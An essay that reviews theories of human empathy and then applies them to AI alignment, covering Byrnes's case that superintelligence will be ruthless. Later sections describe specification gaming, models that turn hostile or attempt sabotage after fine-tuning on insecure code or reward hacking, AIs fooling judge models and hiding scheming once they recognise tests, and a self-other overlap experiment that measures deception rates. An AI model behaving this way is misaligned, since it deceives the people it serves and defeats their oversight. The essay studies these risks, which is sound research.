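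Suppose your boss, Zoe, walks in looking miserable. Inborn detectors in your brainstem respond to her face, voice or walk and switch on a signal that means roughly "I am thinking of a person". Through learning, merely thinking about her can also switch it on. For a fraction of a second, the signal draws your attention away from your own body, so any concept of a feeling that is active in your brain at that moment reflects Zoe's mood rather than yours.

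Other parts of your brain have already learned, from your own bad days, to connect the concept of misery with the bodily state of being miserable. They now pass that state on to the inborn circuits, which can't represent offices or bosses but can handle pleasure, pain and tension. Because you aren't attending to your own body at that moment, learning is off, and your brain doesn't correct the connection when you turn out to feel fine.

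The inborn circuit then issues a reward or punishment of its own. In a simplified form,

R = A × F × P

Here P is how pleased (positive) or displeased (negative) the other person seems, and F runs from −1 for an enemy to +1 for a friend. A is your level of bodily arousal, which reflects how much seems to be at stake. If P is −5 and A is 1, you feel −5 (compassion) when the sufferer is a friend and +5 (spite) when the sufferer is an enemy. If the sufferer is a neighbour who matters less to you, so that A is 0.4, you feel −2.

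Much of this is hypothesis. Byrnes is confident that animals have inborn detectors for their own species and that learning expands the range of things that trigger them. He feels "pretty good" about the brief simulation of another person's feelings, but calls the specific circuits for compassion and spite "much more new and speculative". Nobody has identified the neurons that would represent F. Byrnes suggests looking for the signal that means "I am thinking of a person" by locating the brainstem's face detector and tracing where it sends its output.

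### Sympathy and approval from the same circuit

In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes sorts the circuit's rewards by whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and whether that person is thinking about you.

| | Friend (F above 0) | Enemy (F below 0) |
|---|---|---|
| **Not thinking about you** | Sympathy Reward: you want them to be happy | Schadenfreude Reward: you want them to suffer |
| **Thinking about you** | Approval Reward: you want them to be pleased with you | Provocation Reward: you want to pick fights with them |

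Sympathy Reward follows from the formula. If a friend cheers up after you bring soup, R rises and credit assignment strengthens the thought of bringing soup. After this happens enough times, you come to want the friend's happiness for its own sake.

Explaining Approval Reward takes one more step. The circuit responds strongly to eye contact and to someone calling your name, and at those moments the other person is nearly always thinking about you. So when Zoe's pleasure produces a large reward, she is usually pleased about something you have done. Credit assignment then attaches value to Zoe being pleased with you, not just to her being pleased. If this is right, the wish to be admired did not require a separate evolved circuit. The arousal term would explain why praise from an intimidating boss is more exciting than praise from someone who hardly matters to you.

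Neither reward reliably produces good behaviour. Sympathy Reward makes a friend's suffering unpleasant, but you can end the unpleasantness by helping, by looking away, or by deciding that the sufferer is an enemy, is unimportant or is doing fine. Byrnes finds it harder to explain why people ever keep looking than why they look away, and thinks they keep looking partly because they enjoy imagining how compassionate they must seem. Approval Reward can support cruelty as easily as honesty, and may have supported cruelty among the policemen at Józefów.

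The friend–enemy term could explain why one of those policemen stopped shooting when his victims turned out to be from Kassel. But a theory with separately adjustable terms for attention, arousal and friendship can fit almost any mixture of kindness and cruelty after the event. It will be much easier to test once researchers can measure those quantities independently of the behaviour they are supposed to explain.

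### Two readings of psychopathy

Millidge and Byrnes each have to explain why some people lack concern for others. Millidge thinks psychopaths have a poor reward predictor in general, which hardly generalises from their own pain to other people's. On this view, a lack of empathy is one symptom among several. Millidge points to psychopaths' impulsiveness, risk-taking, shallow emotions and trouble learning from punishment, and rejects the popular picture of them as normal people who merely lack empathy.

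Byrnes suspects that low bodily arousal is the root cause, at least in the cold and fearless type. In the formula, a small A shrinks every social reward. If A is 0.1, a friend's misery that would be worth −5 to most people is worth only −0.5. Hunger does not pass through this circuit, so a psychopath would want food as much as anyone but care little about sympathy or approval.

Millidge's reading predicts that people who learn badly from their own losses will also be callous, but violent men with low psychopathy scores were at least as bad as psychopathic men at learning from changing outcomes. This favours the explanation that psychopaths have a problem specific to other people's feelings. Byrnes's version, in which psychopaths have constantly low arousal, has difficulties too. In one fear-conditioning study, psychopaths with little anxiety had strong bodily reactions. Psychopathic offenders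 also responded much more normally when researchers asked them to empathise, which fits poorly with constantly low arousal unless the request itself raised it.

### Empathy as something children learn

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes doubts that concern for others requires either a special circuit or a happy mistake. Her paper *Empathy is not in our genes* (2018) distinguishes an automatic process that makes you feel something like what another person feels from a second process, in which you interpret that feeling and decide what to do about it. She argues that the automatic process consists of learned associations between how an emotion feels and how it looks or sounds.

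A baby can form some of these associations alone. When she cries, she hears crying and feels distressed, so the sound comes to evoke the feeling. She can't see her own face, so she needs other people to learn which facial expressions go with which feelings. Parents copy their babies' expressions, and people who share an experience, such as a loud bang, often show the same emotion at the same time.

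Babies get a lot of this practice. Heyes cites studies in which Western infants spent about 65% of their waking hours face to face with a caregiver. During that time, one matched the other's behaviour roughly once a minute, and in 79% of cases the adult was copying the baby. At that rate, a baby awake ten hours a day would be imitated about 300 times daily, and well over 100,000 times by the age of 18 months.

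Newborns cry when they hear other newborns cry, which many psychologists take as evidence of inborn empathy. Heyes thinks the details suggest that this response is learned. Newborns cry less at the cries of older babies, and in one study they cried most at recordings of themselves. This makes sense if they learned to associate crying with the sound of their own voices. An inborn response to other people's distress has no obvious reason to be strongest to one's own cries. But another study found a stronger response to other babies, which Heyes attributes to the novelty of their cries, and this makes the evidence for learning less decisive.

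Heyes's most striking evidence comes from a 1982 experiment by Basil Englis and colleagues. Adults repeatedly experienced something pleasant just as they saw another person in distress. After only 16 trials, the observers' faces and bodies showed either indifference to the other person's feelings or a reversed, "sadistic" response. Heyes concludes that people can unlearn empathy, and that a callous society could fail to pass it on. But Byrnes's formula could also explain the result, since someone who suffers whenever you benefit may start to seem like an enemy.

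Heyes's theory can also answer the tofu argument. In the table, the girl was never hurt when her brother was. If she shares his distress half the time, perhaps because the same dog frightens them both, the average r is −5 and V stays near −5. The association will last as long as her surroundings keep causing them to share feelings. But it doesn't by itself make her want to help, because she could also escape the unpleasant feeling by leaving the room. Heyes attributes the choice between helping and leaving to the interpreting process, which can lead to helping or to harm.

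In a later paper, *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes makes a similar case about following norms. She argues that people obey and enforce rules partly through general learning abilities that many animals share, and that children learn to think explicitly about what is allowed or forbidden through conversation and other social interaction.

In the discussion of *Against empathy-by-default*, Matthew Barnett argued that people learn that theft and violence rarely benefit them and come to treat this practical lesson as a moral one. Byrnes objected that using a bookmark is also nearly always a good idea, but nobody thinks it wicked not to use one. He thinks people moralise a rule only when others' opinion of them depends on it, which suggests an inborn interest in approval. Barnett replied that adults teach children to see punching people as a moral matter, but don't teach them to see bookmarks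 that way. This explains how children learn which rules are moral, but not why moral lessons feel so different from advice about bookmarks.

### Babies who watch and toddlers who help

Heyes's position would be hard to defend if babies showed concern for others before they had much chance to learn it. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom seemed to have found something close to this. They showed babies a wooden shape with eyes that was struggling up a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. The babies could then reach for one of the two characters, and all 12 six-month-olds and 14 of 16 ten-month-olds chose the helper.

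A much larger test did not reproduce this. In *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, 37 laboratories on five continents tested 567 babies aged 5.5 to 10.5 months with the same hill scene. Of the babies who watched the social version, 49.34% preferred the helper, about what we would expect by chance. In a version with a lifeless object in place of the climber, 55.85% preferred the character that pushed it up, which was also not significantly different from chance. If about half the babies saw each version, the margin of error for each figure is around six percentage points. A weak preference for the helper could still exist, but not one like the 93% in the original study.

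This removes one of the best-known arguments for an inborn moral sense but does little to weaken Byrnes's position. An infant could reach for a helpful puppet without caring about the one it helped, and an inborn circuit may have no feelings to detect until the infant has had months of learning.

In 2006 Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello reported that most of the 18-month-olds they tested would hand an adult something he had dropped and was straining to reach. They did so less often if he had thrown it down on purpose. But by that age a child has had more than a year of adults smiling back and thanking it for its efforts, so toddlers' helping is compatible with all three accounts.

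### Rats and mice

Experimenters can control what a rodent has lived through, which they can't do with children. In 2020 Julen Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues let rats choose between two levers that gave equal amounts of food. When a rat's preferred lever began to shock a neighbouring rat, many rats used it less. They still did so when the harmful lever gave twice as much food as the other, but not when it gave three times as much.

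Rats that had felt shocks themselves avoided the harmful lever more. Heyes likewise cites studies in which rodents froze when another was shocked only if they had already received shocks. She takes this as support for learning, but it doesn't distinguish between the theories, because Millidge's predictor and the predictors in Byrnes's circuit all have to learn from the animal's own pain before they can generalise.

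Rats will also free a trapped companion. In 2014 Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues found that rats raised from birth with a different strain later freed strangers of that strain but not strangers of their own. Experience therefore seems to determine which animals they help. Byrnes could say that experience sets the friend–enemy term, and Heyes could say that the rats had learned to share feelings with that strain. The motive is also uncertain. *Rescue-like Behaviour in Mice*, a 2019 study, attributed apparent rescues by mice to interest in the device holding the trapped animal.

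In 2025, two papers in *Science* described mice tending unconscious companions. *Reviving-like prosocial behavior in response to unconscious or dead conspecifics in rodents* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that mice groomed their companions, licked their eyes and bit at their mouths. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Lab mice appear to offer first aid care to their unconscious companions*, the mice pulled on the companion's tongue in more than half of cases and removed an object from its mouth 80% of the time. They stopped when the companion woke. *A neural basis for prosocial behavior toward unresponsive individuals* (Sun, Wu and Hong, 2025) reports that this attention speeds recovery, and traces the behavior to activity in part of the amygdala. A third paper, *Rescue-like behavior in a bystander mouse toward anesthetized conspecifics promotes arousal* (Cao, Liu and colleagues,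 2025), links the faster awakening to a nerve pathway from the tongue.

In OPB's *Lab mice may give 'first aid' to unconscious mates* (2025), Whit Tao, one of the researchers, said the mice's apparent first aid must be instinctive because they had never met an unconscious animal before. A scientist outside the team answered that it can't be a simple reflex, because the mice did more for familiar companions than for strangers. Both could be right, since an inborn response may depend on learning who is familiar.

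It is less clear that the mice were trying to help. Arakawa (2025) noticed in *Interpreting mouse's intention from analysis of prosocial behavior* that the unconscious and dead mice lay on their backs, while the sleeping ones, which got little attention, lay on their bellies. Mice rarely see each other belly up, and they may groom a mouth just because it is exposed and the other animal doesn't resist. Placing unconscious mice on their bellies would test this. Even if the urge to groom is inborn and useful, a mouse that grooms because it finds an open mouth does not necessarily value its companion's recovery. Better evidence would be a mouse that learned a new action, such as pressing a lever, because the action woke the other animal.

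*Hypothalamic-amygdala gating of caregiving-like prosocial behavior in mice* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence on whether helping is rewarding. Geng, Wang and colleagues studied mice that licked the injuries of cagemates in pain. They traced a pathway from the hypothalamus through the amygdala to a region central to reward, and found that it drove the care through positive reinforcement. If caring for a companion triggers a reward of its own, r is not zero and the tofu argument no longer applies. The pathway is roughly the kind of wiring Byrnes proposed, but the caregivers first had to share their companions' stress, and they could have learned to share it in the way Heyes describes.

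Upbringing matters in mice too. *Adolescent Social Isolation Induces Persistent Impairments in Emotional Discrimination and Helping Behavior* compared mice raised in groups with mice that lived alone from weaning, at three weeks, until adulthood. The isolated mice sniffed stressed companions normally but did not groom them more than calm ones. Heyes would predict this result, but it could also occur if an inborn circuit needs normal company to develop.

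### Concern that outlasts thousands of corrections

Doctors are a natural test because they see a lot of pain without feeling any themselves. Heyes cites a study in which doctors' brains responded less than other people's to the sight of pain, with the difference appearing within about a tenth of a second. Her theory and Millidge's both predict this. Byrnes can also explain it, because people who find others' pain unpleasant may learn not to attend to it.

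The theories differ more about how far the response should fall. Even at a learning rate of 0.01, a thousand patients would reduce a spillover response that nothing maintains to less than a ten-thousandth of its original strength. Yet most doctors presumably still mind when a patient suffers. Adults also keep learning from what happens to other people. Lockwood, Klein-Flugge and Crockett (2020) found that when people were learning to avoid harming a stranger, activity deep in their brains tracked prediction errors about the stranger's outcomes. Spillover that nothing maintains is therefore the least plausible explanation.

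It is harder to tell whether concern comes from an inborn reward or from constant practice at sharing feelings. The mouse pathway is evidence for some inborn reward, at least for tending a companion in pain, but the isolation study shows that such a reward isn't enough without company. A sharper test would be to raise animals in normal groups but arrange for a companion's distress never to coincide with their own. If they still worked to relieve it after hundreds of exposures, learned matching could not be the whole explanation. If they stopped, Byrnes would have to explain why his circuit had not sustained their concern.

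## Asking whether AI training can supply what the circuitry supplies

An AI system has no hypothalamus and no infancy in which parents copy its expressions. Whichever theory of human concern for others is right, the AI's designers would have to supply that concern in some other way. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes argues that artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning machines far more capable than people, will lie, cheat and steal whenever it benefits from doing so, unless researchers first invent a way to prevent this, which he doubts they will do in time.

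### A reward function with nobody else in it

Byrnes thinks there are only two realistic explanations for how an AI could find the few actions that would let it run an innovative company for years or invent a new science. One is that it imitates people who already know what to do. The other is what he calls consequentialism, in which the AI has preferences about the future and searches for actions that will fulfil them, as reinforcement learning and planning programs do.

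A search for the highest score can sacrifice anything the score doesn't measure. In one well-known case, researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm learned to flip the red block upside down instead. Byrnes expects the same process to turn a harmless goal such as making people happy into a dangerous one, since forcibly drugging them might work best. Likewise, a penalty meant to discourage lying applies only when the lie is caught, so it discourages getting caught.

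Such a machine would resemble the indifferent child in the toy-grabbing simulation, who learned quickly but never minded the tears. An engineer might try to fix this by pressing a reward button whenever a robot follows the rules. In his 2025 essay on human intuitions about alignment, Byrnes predicts that the robot would learn to want to be seen following the rules. The tofu argument suggests that because the robot earns no reward for following a rule unseen, further experience would gradually remove any value it had attached to doing so.

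Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on what a system does and what happens in the world. He says Approval Reward also responds to thoughts, so people can feel proud of honesty that nobody sees. He reports that almost all reward functions in the research literature are behaviorist, and that nobody knows how to build Approval Reward into a machine. Even a complete description of the human circuit might not be enough, because an AI does not grow up in a human body, at human speed, in a human society.

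Shard theorists have reason to doubt the prediction about the button. If the robot is thinking about the rule when the reward arrives, credit assignment could make it value the rule. It might then avoid experiences that would train the value away, much as the dog lover refuses the wire in the brain. It can do this only if it learns to foresee such experiences before they change it, so the order of training could matter as much as the reward.

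A reader raised a different objection in the Alignment Forum comments on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, arguing that a perfect consequentialist is like an infinitely powerful laser, easy to describe mathematically but hard to build. Because the chess computer Deep Blue evaluated only chess positions, it would not have given up a pawn to save humanity, but it would not have bribed a judge either. Byrnes replied that a system can make mistakes and still be callous. He agreed that narrow systems are safe, but expects people to build broad ones because they would be very profitable.

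Byrnes thinks a solution probably exists, because the human brain is itself a reward-driven planner and most people are not ruthless. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he judged the problem less intractable than Yudkowsky does. Even so, when asked for his probability of doom on the podcast Doom Debates in 2026, he reluctantly said 90%.

### Good behaviour learned by imitation

Today's language models mostly do not behave like this, as Byrnes agrees. He attributes this to their training on an enormous amount of human writing. A language model learns to predict what comes next in a text and acts by writing out its predictions, so predicting what a considerate person would write is the same operation as writing it. For a child, predicting and acting are separate, because she predicts the sound of her mother's words but has to move her own mouth to say them. A model can therefore pick up behaviour that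 social rewards produced in people without having those rewards itself.

An example that Pope gave on AXRP suggests that a model might also pick up people's bias in which plans they think of. If you ask people how to get someone's mother out of a burning building, they think of firefighters. They don't think of blowing up the building so that her body flies out, although this would technically get her out. Pope counts this bias as part of people's values. A model that learned from human plans would tend to share it, whereas an unrestricted search would evaluate the explosion only by its score.

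Psychopathic people judge moral dilemmas much as others do, so a model's fluent moral answers show only that it knows the norms. Its conduct as an agent is better evidence of its values. The host of Doom Debates, who largely shares Byrnes's pessimism, had started using Claude Code, a programming agent from Anthropic. He had expected a capable AI to pursue any task to extremes, but Claude Code did the work, stopped and waited for the next instruction.

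But imitated concern can be fragile. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues retrained OpenAI's model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users insecure code without warning them. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about a fifth of the time to selected questions unrelated to code. The same code had no such effect when the users in the examples said they needed it for a computer security class, so the apparent intention behind the code mattered more than the code itself. Researchers at OpenAI later found that retraining such a model on a few hundred harmless examples restored its good behaviour. Anthropic researchers found a similar spread in reinforcement learning. A model trained on text describing ways to cheat on programming tasks learned to use them, and then also attempted sabotage. Telling the model beforehand that such cheating was acceptable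 largely prevented the wider misbehaviour. Narrow retraining can therefore change a model's conduct far more than a weekend with a cult changes most adults, but the change can also be easier to reverse.

### How far imitation can go

Byrnes expects the good behaviour of language models to matter less and less. People invented science and industry with much the same brains as their Stone Age ancestors, and without training data that already described those inventions. Byrnes asks his critics to imagine sealing millions of language models in a box, with a virtual world to explore, for the equivalent of thousands of years. He thinks they would not develop new sciences. A model can imitate someone before or after they spend a month studying a new branch of mathematics. But Byrnes doubts that it can imitate the learning itself well enough to develop a subject that nobody has written about.

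If models could keep learning inside the box, they would need some way to select which new ideas to keep, or their mistakes would accumulate. Byrnes argues that they would have to select ideas for success at some objective, and that centuries of this would erase what the models had learned from people. On this view, language models will stay decent unless they become superintelligent, and the process that makes them superintelligent would also make them ruthless.

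One commenter asked why a model couldn't imitate human inventors, who pursue goals without being ruthless. Another asked how Byrnes knew that imitation and consequentialism were the only options. He replied that if another plausible route to superintelligence existed, many people would be working on it and he would have heard about it. His reply is a reasonable guess about current research, but it doesn't rule out a mixture of the two in which human habits still guide the search.

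Byrnes published the argument in February 2026. Around that time he told Doom Debates that language models struggle more the further they get from their training data, though he admitted some surprise at how much they could do. His claim has since become harder to defend, because AI systems solved a series of well-known open problems in mathematics during 2026.

These results show that AI can go well beyond what people have already worked out. They don't meet the sealed-box standard, because people had posed the problems and developed the fields around them. Proofs are also unusually easy to check, so a learner gets a much clearer signal than it would while founding a new science. Byrnes could attribute the results to reinforcement learning, but then he would have to explain why that training hadn't already made the models ruthless. If the results came mainly from imitation, he underestimated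 how far imitation can go.

The growing share of reinforcement learning in training raises the same problem. Byrnes holds that language models get nearly all their abilities from pretraining, the initial stage in which they learn to predict text. A study he cites, by Yang Yue and colleagues (2025), found that reinforcement learning made models more likely to solve a problem on the first try, but that the original models solved at least as many problems when both were given many tries. This suggests that the training mostly made existing abilities more reliable. A commenter replied that such papers may soon be out of date because developers keep adding more reinforcement learning.

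Byrnes answered that the computing spent on each stage is a poor measure of its influence. Suppose a model writes 10,000 tokens, or fragments of words, while attempting a problem, and then learns only whether it passed or failed, which is at most one bit of information. When the model predicts 10,000 tokens of human text, it gets a correction for every token. Developers could therefore spend most of their computing on reinforcement learning while the model learned most of what it knew from human text. But a few bits can have a large effect if they determine which of its many learned characters the model usually adopts.

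Byrnes listed results that would trouble him. He would definitely be confused if a company skipped pretraining, used only reinforcement learning, and got a model that was not psychopathic. He would probably be confused if a model stayed decent after so much reinforcement learning that its written reasoning no longer resembled any language. And he might be confused if a decent model produced results that its pretrained version would almost never have reached, even with clever sampling. The mathematical discoveries may meet this last condition, but showing that would require testing the pretrained versions on the same problems.

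### Keeping a good character while learning

A more hopeful commenter suggested repeating character training for as long as a model keeps learning. In character training, developers train a model to act according to a written description of good character. The commenter thought that repeating it was more than 50% likely to produce nice AIs. People's values also influence what they learn next, because they choose projects that fit their values and often notice when success at a project conflicts with those values.

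In the Alignment Forum discussion, Byrnes replied that character training relies on what a model has learned from human writing. The words "I will be honest" make honest text more likely because people who write them are usually honest afterwards. If everybody who wrote them immediately lied, the same training would produce a model that lies. The further a model drifts from human writing, the less reason we have to expect character training to work.

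A simple calculation shows why this matters. Let K be the strength of a model's good character, starting at 1. Suppose each round of independent learning removes 5% of it, and character training then restores a fraction c of whatever is missing:

K ← 0.95K + c(1 − 0.95K)

The table compares three cases. In the last, character training weakens along with the character it relies on.

| Rounds of learning | No character training (c = 0) | Constant strength (c = 0.05) | Weakening (c = 0.05K) |
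|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.17 |

With training of constant strength, the model's character stops declining at about half its original strength. So independent learning need not erase good character completely, even if it continues without limit. Byrnes's conclusion requires something like the last column, where the decline never stops. After ten rounds, the two kinds of training give almost the same results, so a short experiment could easily miss the difference.

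Developers could try to keep the training constant by having a separate, unchanging model judge the learner's conduct. Byrnes thinks strong training would teach the learner to fool the judge, while weak training would eventually fail to correct it. His objection is plausible if the learner becomes much cleverer than its judge. It is weaker if developers can improve the judge as well, though they would then have to make sure the judge kept its good character.

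### Copying the mechanism

Some critics of shard theory argue that AI won't face the evolutionary pressures that made people empathetic, so it is naive to expect empathy from it. Turner replied that the same reasoning would prove aeroplanes can't fly, because nobody bred them for flight. Engineers need to understand how something works, which is a different question from why it evolved. Another defender of the theory noted that no bird can lift a ton, yet aircraft using the same aerodynamic principles can.

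Readers then disagreed about how much birds had helped. Wilbur Wright said he had watched birds roll by changing the angle of their wing tips, and the brothers later found a way to do the same by twisting an aeroplane's wings. Decades afterwards, Orville denied that they had learned anything useful from birds. A sceptical reader thought engineers could have worked out the basic idea of pushing air downwards without seeing an animal fly.

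Turner's reply refutes the claim that artificial concern is impossible, but gives no reason to expect it by default. Byrnes could accept the whole reply, since he studies the brain to find a mechanism worth copying. Failure is also easier to detect in an aircraft than in an AI, because an AI that acts considerately without any concern for others may pass every test.

Pope would prefer AI to form values by the same process as people. On AXRP, he pointed out that the brain's rewards guide learning throughout life, whereas developers usually trained language models on text first and added rewards at the end. He welcomed an Anthropic paper that mixed human preferences into pretraining from the start. Mixing them in earlier changes the timing of the feedback, but it doesn't settle what should count as good. If Byrnes is right, a trainer who leaves out the inborn social rewards is leaving out something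 that human values depend on.

A commenter on Byrnes's essay thought that developers don't need to copy any particular circuit. Human ancestors who only pretended to care about their friends risked exposure, so evolution favoured people who really cared. Developers could put AI under similar pressure, with better tools, because they can inspect its internal workings and test it in invented situations. Byrnes replied that pretending is easy for anyone who doesn't find it emotionally draining, and that a clever AI will often recognise a test. If developers use signs of scheming as a training signal, they may also teach the AI to hide those signs. They could instead use inspection only to decide whether to release a model, but they would still need some other way to train a better one.

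### Attempts to build concern in

Researchers have tried several substitutes for the human circuit. In 2019, Bart Bussmann and colleagues introduced Empathic DQN, a program that estimates how good an action would be for itself and how good the result would be if it were in another agent's place, then combines the two estimates to choose what to do. In two simple grid worlds, this reduced the harm it did to others. But the program evaluates the other agent's position by what would be good for itself, so a robot built this way might offer a hungry person an electric socket instead of food.

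Joshua Hewson's 2024 proposal for intrinsic kindness would address this by having an AI build models of people's minds and treat what is rewarding for them as rewarding for itself. This system would know that the person wanted food. But its reward would still depend on its own estimate of what people want, so a powerful planner might look for ways to raise that estimate without helping anyone.

Leonardo Christov-Moore and colleagues, including Antonio Damasio, argued in 2023 that machines that understand feelings without sharing them would be sociopathic. They proposed basing empathy in machines on an artificial form of vulnerability, which would make harm matter to the machines. Naoto Yoshida and Kingson Man tested a related idea in 2024 with simulated agents that had to keep their own internal states healthy. Agents learned to help a partner when their own state worsened along with the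 partner's, but not when they could only observe the partner's state.

This closely matches the distinction between cognitive and affective empathy, and it shows that a simple artificial link can make helping worthwhile. But the experimenters imposed the link, and the agents could not remove it. A more capable agent might find it easier to remove the link than to help, much as people look away from suffering.

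The most developed experiment with language models borrows from research on kidney donors, whose brains respond to their own pain and a stranger's in unusually similar ways. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) gave each model a story in which it and a burglar named Bob both want to steal an expensive object. Bob asks which of two rooms holds the object. The model deceives him if it recommends the other room, which holds something cheap.

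The researchers trained each model on pairs of sentences that differed only in whom they were about. In one, the model plans to steal an item and has to suggest a room to itself. In the other, Bob plans to steal it and the model has to suggest a room to Bob. The researchers measured the model's internal activity for each sentence at one layer of the network, and adjusted the model to reduce the average squared difference between the two. They never rewarded an honest answer directly. The table shows how often each of three models deceived Bob and gives each model's size in billions of adjustable parameters.

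| Test | Mistral (7) | Gemma (27) | CalmeRys (78) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglar story, before training | 73.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Burglar story, untrained but told to be honest | 73.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Burglar story, after training | 17.3% | 9.4% | 2.7% |
| Treasure hunt, before training | 100% | 100% | 99.6% |
| Treasure hunt, after training | 99.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Escape room, before training | 98.8% | 98.8% | 100% |
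| Escape room, after training | 59.2% | 6.6% | 0.5% |

The treasure hunt and escape room were new stories, so the two larger models had learned more than the first story's wording. The smallest model changed much less. Scores on a general test of ability fell slightly in the larger models, from 8.81 to 8.40 and from 8.96 to 8.5. After training, the models could still distinguish themselves from Bob. When a model and Bob had seen the same object in different places, two of the models always said correctly where Bob thought it was, and the third was right 95% of the time.

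Carauleanu and colleagues also trained simulated agents with reinforcement learning. One agent was given information about which of two landmarks was the real goal. A second agent, which lacked this information, tended to follow the first. The first agent could earn rewards by luring the second into a trap at the false landmark. Overlap training made this deception less common.

Reducing deception is useful, but these results are weak evidence of concern for others. A model suggesting a room to itself would choose the one with the valuable object, so training it to have similar internal activity when it advises Bob may just teach it to give Bob the same answer. A better test would put honesty and kindness in conflict, for example by placing something in the room that would injure Bob. Even in people, the strength of the brain's response to another person's pain did not predict how reluctant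 they were to profit from it.

The overlap may also disappear if the model later learns from rewards of its own. If misleading Bob earns a reward and telling him the truth does not, a model that distinguishes its own interests from Bob's will do better, so further training would tend to separate the two again. This is the tofu argument applied to a machine. An experimenter could test it by training models for overlap, rewarding them for an unrelated competitive task, and then asking them Bob's question again.

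## Drawing an inference from people to machines

Either ordinary learning among other people is enough to produce concern for others, or the learner also needs an innate social reward. No single study shows which hypothesis is correct, but Bayes' rule can be used to combine several weak findings.

### Updating on several findings

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds. If a hypothesis has a probability of 75%, the odds in its favour are 3 to 1. For the hypothesis that an innate social reward is needed,

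new odds = old odds × P(finding | innate reward needed) / P(finding | learning is enough)

The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 2 means the finding is twice as likely if an innate reward is needed than if it is not, and a ratio of 1 means the finding has no bearing on the question.

Suppose someone starts out undecided. The likelihoods in this table are invented to show the method.

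| Finding | Likelihood if learning is enough | Likelihood if an innate reward is needed | Ratio | Probability that an innate reward is needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | – | – | 50% |
| Callousness is heritable | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 50% |
| Children's sharing moves towards local norms | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 43% |
| Psychopathic offenders' brains respond weakly to others' pain unless someone asks them to empathise | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2 | 60% |
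| Mice find it rewarding to tend a companion in pain | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3 | 82% |

Heritability doesn't change the estimate because people could inherit differences in how they learn as easily as differences in a social reward. The other ratios are open to dispute. Larsen, the critic of the psychopathy diagnosis, wrote in Nautilus that no reliable evidence links psychopathy to brain abnormalities. A reader who agrees would set the ratio for the brain scans to 1, which lowers the final figure to 69%. The mice may also have had to learn to share their companions' stress before caring for them became rewarding. If that also reduces the ratio for the mice from 3 to 1.5, the final figure falls to 53%, close to the starting estimate. The starting estimate matters just as much, since someone who began at 20% and used the original ratios would also end at 53%.

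Multiplying the ratios assumes that, whichever hypothesis is true, one finding doesn't make another more likely. The experiment with dots on a wall probably violates this assumption. Prisoners with high psychopathy scores could take someone else's point of view when asked but did so less automatically, much like the offenders in the scanner. Adding this result with the same likelihoods, 0.3 and 0.6, would raise the 82% to 90%. But such men may do little more than an experimenter asks. If so, anyone who knew about the scans should have expected the dots result under either hypothesis, and the figure should stay at 82%.

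Even a well-founded 82% probability that humans need an innate reward would be a conclusion about people. Suppose a machine has a 60% chance of coming to care about us if learning is enough for humans, and a 30% chance if humans need an innate reward. The second chance isn't zero because imitation or an engineered substitute might replace the reward. The machine's overall chance is then 0.18 × 0.6 + 0.82 × 0.3, or about 35%. Lowering the 82% to 53% raises this only to 44%. The result depends heavily on the 60% and the 30%, which we can't get from studies of people.

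### One callous person and one callous model

Suppose that one person in a hundred is callous, which is within the range that surveys suggest, and that one training run in a hundred produces a callous model. If people turn out callous independently of one another, a million of them will almost always include between 9,700 and 10,300 who are callous. The other 990,000 or so can refuse to deal with them, sack them or put them in prison. With a million copies of one model, there is a 99% chance that none are callous and a 1% chance that all of them are. The average number of callous agents is 10,000 in both cases, but if the model is callous, no copy of it will restrain the others.

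The table shows how much this matters for a committee of five that decides by majority vote. In every row, each member has a 1% chance of being callous.

| Members of the committee | Chance that at least three are callous |
|---|---|
| Five people, or five models that fail independently | 1 in 100,000 |
| Five models that share a tenth of their failures | 1 in 1,000 |
| Five copies of one model | 1 in 100 |

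In the middle row, a flaw common to all five models, perhaps in their training text, makes them all callous one time in a thousand. This shared flaw makes a callous majority about a hundred times as likely as it would be if the models failed independently.

According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a few similar models are likely to power many AI agents if current trends continue, and those agents would share failure modes and security weaknesses. Buying models from several companies may not solve the problem. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than expected by chance, and warns that similar agents may oversee one another poorly. However, *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that we can't say models agree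 too much without first deciding how much independent models would agree. For example, if a question has one very tempting wrong answer, two independent models may both choose it.

Economists and computer scientists have studied a related problem in hiring and lending. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) with showing that a scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off when everyone uses it, because they all make the same mistakes. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether a shared algorithm makes it more likely that the same people will be shut out everywhere. Those doubts concern applicants for jobs and loans, so they don't affect the committee, whose members have to stop one another.

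Copying also has an advantage, because a test that exposes a fault in one copy exposes it in all of them. If each new model has a 1% chance of being callous, a developer who releases one a year for 20 years without testing has an 18% chance of releasing at least one callous model. If tests catch nine in ten callous models before release, the chance falls to 2%. A society can't test all its members like this, let alone discard those who fail. But the 2% figure is too low if callous models can detect the tests and behave well until they end.

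### Kindness among equals

Most of the people in these studies lived among others about as powerful as themselves and could be arrested and tried. An AI far more capable than any person might have no equals and no court able to punish it. No person has been in quite that position, but researchers have studied milder versions of it.

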